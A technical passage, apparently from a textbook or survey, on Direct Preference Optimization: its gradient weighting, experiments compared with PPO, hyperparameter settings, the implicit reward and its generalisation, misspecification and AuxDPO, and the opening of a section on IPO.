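$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma(-\beta\rho)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues give this formula in their main text. The derivation in their appendix reverses the sign inside the sigmoid, which would put the largest weight on the pairs the policy has already learned.

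The first term in the inner brackets is the direction of an ordinary supervised step on the chosen response, and the second is the reverse of such a step on the rejected response. Both have the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ is one minus the implied probability of the recorded choice, so it measures the prediction error on that pair, as the residual does in logistic regression.

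| $\rho$ | $\beta\rho$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | Implied preference | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which has fallen to 0.38 in the running example. Once a pair is well separated, it has almost no influence on training. The weight never exceeds 1, so a pair that the policy gets badly wrong counts at most twice as much as it did at the start. This limits the harm from a single wrong label, but a mislabelled pair keeps a large weight while the weights of correctly labelled pairs shrink.

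The $\beta$ in front of the expectation has little effect on updates made with RMSprop or AdamW, the optimisers commonly used for DPO. Both divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's magnitude, which largely cancels a constant factor. $\beta$ affects training mainly through the sigmoid, where it determines how far $\rho$ must rise before the weight becomes small.

### One update in a small model

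A policy with three possible responses shows the effect of a single step. Each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The chosen and rejected responses each start with probability 0.25, and the third response, which is not in the data, starts with 0.5.

In this model, $\rho$ is the chosen response's logit minus the rejected one's, minus a constant. The update therefore raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 20 (far too large for a real network, but convenient here), this amount is $20 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$. The new probabilities are 0.53 for the chosen response, 0.07 for the rejected one and 0.39 for the third. The third response loses probability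 even though its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The score difference is now 2, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. The weight has dropped to $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$, so the next step moves each logit by 0.9.

In a real network, the two responses share parameters, so a step that raises one log-probability can raise the other too. A small enough gradient step on one pair still raises that pair's $\rho$, unless the two log-probabilities have identical gradients, because the loss depends only on $\rho$. The step can do this by raising the chosen response's probability or by lowering the rejected one's. In practice it is typically the latter, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

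### Removing the weight

The reference model appears in the gradient only inside the weight, so without the weight it has no influence on the update. The update then follows the gradient of $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. Training can keep pushing the rejected response's log-probability towards minus infinity, because each further reduction of a given size raises this difference by the same amount.

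Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which maximises the log-probability of the chosen response and minimises that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient on the second term. They print two of its summaries of Reddit posts, which both begin with a few words related to the post and then repeat "when" until the end. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless, which they attribute to minimising the rejected response's log-probability without constraint.

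Two samples are weak evidence, and the comparison is not a controlled ablation of the weight alone. The explanation is still plausible, because the objective without the weight has no lower bound. The samples cannot show whether the exact shape of the sigmoid matters or whether any rule that stops updating on well-separated pairs would be enough.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task in which they knew the true reward. The policy, GPT-2-large, was given the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each four. The continuation with the higher classifier score won each pair.

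They then compared the methods by the reward each achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, they varied how far the policy moved by changing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. They measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, even when PPO could use the classifier itself instead of a learned reward model. Errors in a reward model therefore cannot explain the gap, which arose because PPO optimised the same objective less well.

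The classifier always labels the same response in a pair as preferred, so this is the unanimous case, where the DPO loss has no finite minimum. How far each policy moved depended on training time as well as on $\beta$. DPO did well here without converging to the optimum from its derivation.

For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, which was PPO's best setting. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned model, while DPO's fell much less. They had barely tuned $\beta$, so more tuning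 might have improved DPO's results.

Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to compare DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, with PPO's. People preferred DPO's in 58% of cases, based on 272 responses. GPT-4's judgements depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked which summary was better and more concise, but only 47% when the prompt did not mention concision. Without that instruction, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used the prompt about concision for their main results. Two people agreed on only 65% of these pairs, which suggests that the two methods' summaries were often hard to tell apart.

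The same two models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

On the Anthropic dialogues, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. It performed about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Rafailov and colleagues used this best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO because the public PPO model they tried was no better than the base model, so the dialogue experiment does not compare DPO with PPO directly. They tested models only up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

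### Later comparisons with PPO

Xu and colleagues doubted that PPO had been tested fairly. They improved it with three changes: rescaling the advantages (the estimates of how much better than expected each response was), using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. They then compared PPO with both DPO and an iterative form of DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the labelled responses.

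| Task and measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

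The first three rows are for Llama 2 7B and the last two are for Code Llama 34B. PPO does best in every row except safety, where iterative DPO matches it. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue models directly, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

The dialogue result is the most useful for choosing between PPO and DPO, because both learned from the same human comparisons. PPO scored 0.706 there even without the three improvements, compared with 0.611 for DPO. On the APPS programming problems, however, PPO beat the supervised model only with the improvements. Without them, it reduced the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%.

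DPO's helpfulness figures depend partly on the choice of training data. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, DPO scored +2.46 for helpfulness, and 80.8% of its answers were safe. When they also removed the pairs in which both answers were safe, safety rose to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86 because those pairs had taught the model which of two acceptable answers was more useful. The table shows the results with both kinds of pairs removed.

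On code, PPO used the results of running each program as its reward, while DPO trained only on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. For CodeContests, those programs came from the dataset, not the model. The DPO-trained model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Its training seems to have collapsed, so the result is little evidence of how a stable DPO run would compare with PPO.

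Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the DPO loss not directly constraining responses outside the preference data. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to such a response as soon as the policy starts to favour it. Xu and colleagues also prove that the DPO loss has minimisers that PPO could never produce, but their example requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns.

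The improvement from iterative DPO in dialogue supports their explanation, since fresh samples bring the data closer to what the policy generates. It also fits the modest overall advantage for reinforcement learning that Lambert reports. DPO's 2023 lead over PPO was measured against the PPO implementations available to Rafailov and colleagues.

More recent open recipes often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* compares them on a 7B model, where the reinforcement learning stage uses an algorithm derived from GRPO and rewards mostly from automatic checks, such as running code or comparing a final answer. The supervised starting model averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.8 gap between the two methods used alone means little. The two methods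 also improved different skills. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, DPO alone lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 82.8.

### Settings in current use

The defaults have hardly changed since 2023. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ (0.5 for summarisation), a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ reached after 150 warm-up steps, and batches of 64 pairs. Hugging Face's DPO trainer has the same default $\beta$ and learning rate, which is a fiftieth of the general default in the company's training software. The documentation suggests a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$ for adapters, because training updates only the new weights.

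The trainer defaults to three passes over the data, but Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 models for one. Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose among the resulting models by their benchmark scores, supplemented by informal questioning. It tuned the dataset size because it found that stopping early was important for good results.

The largest difference between current recipes is in how they add up the log-probabilities. The derivation of DPO calls for a sum over tokens, and long responses then tend to produce larger log-ratios simply because they have more tokens. A common variant divides each response's log-ratio by its length before taking the difference:

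$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Hugging Face provides this length-normalised form as an alternative to its default, which uses the sum. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* associates it with the OLMo models and uses it with $\beta = 5$ to train the 7B version of OLMo 2. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a 1B run with the same loss and $\beta$, at a learning rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. *WildTrace* (2026) also reports $\beta = 5$ for a run on Olmo 3 7B, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 32 and one pass over the data.

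A $\beta$ of 5 is fifty times the usual 0.1, but it multiplies a per-token average, which is much smaller than the sum. If both responses have 50 tokens, $\bar\rho$ is $\rho/50$, and the two settings give the same loss. If both have 500 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 on averages corresponds to 0.01 on sums.

When the two responses differ in length, no single conversion works. Suppose the chosen response in the running example has 30 tokens and the rejected one has 20. The average log-ratios are $3/30 = 0.1$ and $-2/20 = -0.1$, so $\bar\rho = 0.2$. With $\beta = 5$, the logit is 1, the implied preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.313, compared with a preference of 0.62 and a loss of 0.474 for the summed version. The averaged loss also no longer corresponds exactly to the KL-regularised objective, which uses the log-ratio of the whole response.

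## Reading the implicit reward and judging how far to trust it

A model trained with DPO can score responses as well as write them. Its score for a response is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the running example, the chosen response has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and the rejected one $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$. Their difference is the logit in the DPO loss.

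With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of 0.3 means that training has made the response $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as it was under the reference model. Treating the reward as a measure of quality requires further assumptions about the mathematics and about how the trained network handles text it has not seen.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. All rewards equivalent to a given one form an equivalence class. Rewards in the same class fit any preference data equally well, because $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison. They also share an optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ changes every policy's objective by the same amount.

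Suppose the three-response example has a second prompt, whose responses A, B and C are also worth 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. For this prompt, the reference model already gives the best response, B, a probability of 0.8, and gives A and C 0.1 each. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policies have the following implicit rewards.

| Response | True reward | Implicit reward, first prompt | Implicit reward, second prompt |
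|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.742 | −2.015 |
| B | 2.197 | 1.455 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.693 | −0.049 | −1.322 |

B is equally good in both cases, but its implicit reward is eight times as high for the first prompt, where the reference model rarely produced it. The difference in implicit reward between B and A is 2.197 for both prompts. A developer can use implicit rewards to choose among answers to the same prompt, but not to decide which of two prompts the model answered better, or to discard every answer below a fixed score.

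### What Theorem 1 establishes

By Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, restricting rewards to the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ excludes no equivalence class of rewards, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability and $\beta$ is positive. Every class then contains a reward of this form for some policy $\pi$.

To prove it, take any reward $r$ in the class and its optimal policy $\pi_r$. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

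$$r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The left-hand side differs from $r$ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so it belongs to the same class. The right-hand side has the required form.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one such member. If the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so $e^{f(x)/\beta} = 1$ and $f(x) = 0$. DPO selects the member for which

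$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = 1$$

In other words, it selects the reward whose partition function is 1. Both columns of implicit rewards in the table satisfy this condition.

This choice determines what a score of zero means. The implicit reward averages $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is never positive, over responses sampled from the reference model, and $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is never negative, over responses sampled from the policy. These averages are −0.31 and +0.40 for the first prompt in the table. A trained model's own answers therefore have a positive implicit reward on average, and would even if the preference labels had been random.

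Rafailov and colleagues use the same normalisation to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but without a baseline like this, the gradient estimates can vary widely between samples. PPO has to learn a baseline with its critic, whereas the implicit reward already includes one.

### Splitting the reward over tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

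$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

It is tempting to read each term as the quality of one token. The original derivation gives no basis for this, because it treats the whole response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as a separate decision. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the best KL-penalised reward attainable from there on. For the optimal policy,

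$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is an advantage in the reinforcement learning sense. It is the reward for the token itself plus the change that the token makes in the value of the rest of the response.

Suppose that each response in the earlier example, with rewards of 2 and 0, now has two tokens, and that only the first token determines the reward. A standard reward model scores only the finished response, so PPO receives the reward at the last token. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the probability of the good first token from 0.5 to 0.88 and leaves the second token's probability unchanged. The first token then has an implicit reward of $\log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57$ and the second has an implicit reward of 0, so the credit goes to the token that determined the reward.

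Adding up the advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values of $V$ and leaves the total reward minus $V$ at the prompt. People's preferences depend only on these totals, so many different per-token rewards fit the same preferences. For example, moving reward from a later token to an earlier one changes no total. The log-ratios are one way to split the total among tokens. They show how much each token shifted the expected outcome according to the trained model, which may not match a person's judgement of the token in isolation. A token that completes an earlier mistake can have a reward near zero.

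This interpretation also depends on training having found the right policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that the log-ratios are always the advantages for some reward, and that the training data determine how close this reward is to the true one. Their direct evidence is qualitative. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level position to a management one. The tokens with the two errors stood out in the implicit rewards, while the rest kept similar values. A handful of such examples makes the idea plausible but gives no error rate, and they call for a larger study.

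Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that, for the optimal policy, searching for the most probable response is the same as searching for the one with the highest KL-penalised reward. Beam search approximates this search by keeping several partial responses at each step. On 256 test posts, using five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often. They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

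The per-token form matters most for long reasoning, where a developer may want a process reward, which scores each intermediate step. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that a developer can score a step using only the log-probabilities of its tokens. This score is an advantage, so a low score for a correct step may mean only that the step added little to the chance of success.

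### Training logs, new responses and fresh labels

The code published by Rafailov and colleagues returns the implicit rewards along with the loss, and most DPO software logs them during training. The logs usually contain the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin between them, and the reward accuracy.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, meaning that $\rho$ is positive. Ranking accuracy instead compares the two responses' probabilities under the policy alone. Before the first update, every pair is tied. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, so their reward accuracy starts at 50%, but it starts at zero in code that counts only positive differences.

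Reward accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so the running example counts as fully correct although the implied preference is only 62%. The margin, the average of $\beta\rho$, reflects size, but it grows with $\beta$ and with the length of the responses, so margins from runs with different settings are hard to compare. Both figures can keep improving on the training pairs after the model has stopped learning anything that generalises, so the developer should compute them on held-out pairs as well.

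In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers that GPT-4 compared. Held-out reward accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 80.5% across twelve combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and training length.

The average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall while the margin between them grows, which often alarms people. Part of the reason, as derived above, is that the implicit reward of samples from the reference model must fall on average as the policy moves away from it. If the developer first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble such samples, so their rewards tend to fall too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed this pattern on the Reddit summaries. When they skipped the fine-tuning step,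 the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero.

Scoring a new response requires running both the trained model and the reference model on it and subtracting the reference's log-probability from the trained model's. This takes two passes, where a separate reward model needs one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe a related use in V-STaR, a 2024 system where one model writes several candidate solutions and a DPO-trained model ranks them by likelihood. They also discuss methods that steer a larger untuned model using the token log-ratios of a small tuned one. At each step, these methods multiply the large model's token probabilities by a power of the small model's probability ratio, then rescale them to sum to 1.

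The implicit reward can also label fresh pairs for iterative DPO. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, sampled eight answers to each prompt in a new set, used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected responses, and ran DPO again. In one version the scores came from the implicit reward, and in the other from an explicit reward model, a separate network trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions.

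| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

Over the two rounds, the model's own labels raised the win rate a little, but the explicit reward model's labels raised it by almost four times as much. The comparison involves a single small model, and Lin and colleagues report no spread for these figures.

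### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues' main experiments measured how well each kind of reward picks the preferred response. They used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, with three training datasets: UltraFeedback, the Anthropic dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, then tested both on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. They used three random seeds throughout. The table averages their results over the three models.

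| Training data | Held-out pairs, implicit | Held-out pairs, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither the implicit nor the explicit reward is consistently more accurate. On the other datasets, the explicit model won over 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average. Both rewards lose far more accuracy than that when the data change. Even the explicit model's 66% accuracy on unfamiliar data is not very good, since guessing would score 50%.

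The other datasets differ from the training set in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. Gemma-2B's implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

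Results on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for chat, safety and reasoning, were less uniform. With Gemma-2B trained on the Arena votes, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% and the explicit model 56.3%. The explicit model did better after training on the Anthropic dialogues (68.5% against 61.6%) and on UltraFeedback (69.4% against 63.8%). The choice of training data can thus matter more than the kind of reward.

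A policy with a less accurate implicit reward does not necessarily write worse text. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiments, DPO still beat PPO on unfamiliar news articles. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simpler training.

### Proposed explanations for the gap

The gap is odd because the two kinds of reward can share the same starting network, data and loss. Lin and colleagues cite a conjecture that DPO has the harder task because its network must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. If so, the gap should be widest in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

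Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can be accurate even if the policy can't produce correct answers. The reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, and a large relative change can leave the probability tiny. Suppose the correct answers to a problem have a total probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, making each of them $e^5$ times as probable gives them a reward advantage of about 0.5 over wrong answers, but their total probability is only about $10^{-18}$.

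Razin and colleagues tested whether an implicit reward must learn to generate correct answers in order to verify them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of a correct and an incorrect route. On new graphs, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%, but the DPO-trained model produced no correct routes when asked to generate them. This shows that an implicit reward can verify without learning to generate, although it leaves open whether the extra demand of generation does some harm in other tasks.

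Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the exact wording of responses. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the response, the list of numbers in which the network encodes the text. If only the final layer changes in training, one update on a pair changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ (to a prompt $\bar x$) in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x, y_w} - h_{x, y_l} \big\rangle$$

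where $h$ is the hidden representation and the brackets denote an inner product. The reward rises if the representation of the new response is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so their rewards rise together.

For an implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares each token of the new response with each token of the two training responses. Matching tokens push the reward in the expected direction. If the tokens differ but would be plausible in each other's place, the effect can reverse. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely.

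For example, in the small model from the previous section, one update on the chosen and rejected responses also lowered the third response's probability from 0.5 to 0.39. If the third response were a paraphrase of the chosen one, its log-ratio would be −0.24, so its implicit reward would be negative even though it meant the same thing as the chosen response.

In a simplified setting where the hidden representations stay fixed and every training response is a single token, an implicit reward is never more than 50% accurate on pairs of unseen tokens. The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores before normalisation, so training adjusts the weights of those tokens and leaves all others unchanged. An explicit reward model can still rank unseen tokens correctly if its representations separate good ones from bad.

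Real training changes the representations too, so Razin and colleagues ran experiments without these restrictions. In the first, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen response was always one of four that agreed, and the rejected response was one of four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so a score this low means that training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. This was an extreme case, because there were only eight distinct responses to learn from.

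The second experiment used UltraFeedback and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The explicit models had higher accuracy more often than the implicit rewards did, both on these versions and on the original test set. On mathematics and code, where the content itself was new, the implicit rewards did about as well or better.

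These results agree only partly with those of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' other datasets consist mostly of general questions and summaries in different wording, so Razin and colleagues would predict the advantage found there for explicit models. The two studies' results conflict on mathematics and code. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B scored 71.7% with the implicit reward after training on UltraFeedback, but 83.0% with the explicit model. Razin and colleagues' finding has more support because it rests on six models rather than one, but it may not hold for every model.

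The evidence favours using the implicit reward to score responses similar to those in the training pairs, and using an explicit reward model, when one is available, to label fresh samples. A developer who wants to rely on the implicit reward can paraphrase some held-out responses and check whether the ranking stays the same.

### When the network cannot express the true reward

Theorem 1 establishes that a suitable policy exists for every class of rewards. It does not establish that a particular network can represent that policy. When it cannot, DPO's result depends on how often judges compared each pair, and Gopalan and colleagues show why. Of all the implicit rewards $r$ that the network can express, DPO with unlimited data finds the one that minimises

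$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big( p(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\|\, p_r(y \succ y' \mid x) \big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times judges compared the pair, $p$ is their preference probability, and $p_r$ is the probability that $r$ implies. If the terms cannot all be zero at once, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the most frequently compared pairs have the most influence on the result.

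The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore raise A's probability relative to C's only by lowering B's relative to C's. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so the three responses are equally likely. The results for $\beta = 1$ are as follows.

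| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns correctly that A is better than C. But this also makes B, the best response, the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the reference model. This happens even though the only noise in the data is the judges' own variation and the optimiser has found the exact minimum. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot end up below the reference model on average reward, whatever network is used. The reference model has no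 KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must have at least as much average reward.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues defend DPO's generality with a token-level version of Theorem 1, in which log-ratios can represent any per-token reward up to equivalence. Their proof also assumes the policy can be any distribution, so it does not resolve this objection. They leave open whether DPO or a method with a separate reward model performs better in practice.

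A better defence of DPO is that real networks are large. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs, as Gopalan and colleagues themselves note, so it can probably fit nearly all the recorded comparisons at once. The trade-off that makes DPO fail in the one-parameter example then mostly disappears from the training data, and the result depends on how the network generalises to other responses. Explicit reward models are also finite networks, and the guarantee for RLHF assumes an accurate reward, which few developers have, as the 66% accuracy on unfamiliar data suggests. The one-parameter example proves that DPO can fail in this way but does not show how often it does.

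Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, AuxDPO. It adds one trainable number $\delta$ for each training response, so that the logit for a pair becomes $\beta\rho + \delta_w - \delta_l$. Left free, these numbers could fit every label without any change to the policy. A penalty therefore keeps the following average, taken over all the training responses, close to zero:

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \delta_{w,i}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) + \delta_{l,i}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i) \Big)$$

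Near the reference model, adding such a $\delta$ to the reward would not change the policy that RLHF produces. The extra numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the network cannot represent.

In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which treats A and B alike and goes into $\delta$. AuxDPO therefore reaches $\theta = -0.5$ however often each pair occurs, if the data cover all three pairs. This removes the reversal but gives B a probability of only 0.51, compared with 0.66 for RLHF. The theory behind AuxDPO is accurate only for a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference model. At common settings, the policy can move far from it.

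Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers from the exam itself gave 46.6% with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's 14-point gain on exam questions after training on general chat preferences is surprisingly large and needs independent replication. The improvement may not come from correcting misspecification, since AuxDPO's extra numbers could also help by absorbing wrong labels.

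## IPO: moving the score difference to a fixed target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error, so training moves each pair's score difference to a set value and holds it there. Azar and colleagues designed it for data in which one response always wins, where the DPO loss has no finite minimum.

### Unanimous labels and the unbounded optimum

If one response in a pair wins every comparison, the DPO loss approaches its lower bound of zero only as the other response's probability approaches zero. This holds for any value of $\beta$, so $\beta$, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, does not affect where full optimisation ends.

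The recorded verdicts on a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. With many verdicts on the pair, the best logit is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the score difference settles at about 14. With a single verdict, the winner's recorded share is 100%, and no finite score difference minimises the loss. In one pair out of five, the judge picks $y_2$, and full optimisation would drive the probability of $y_1$ to zero even though most people prefer it. Even with three judges per pair, all three agree 52% of the time. A language model can probably fit nearly all its recorded comparisons at once, so it can come close to these unbounded optima.

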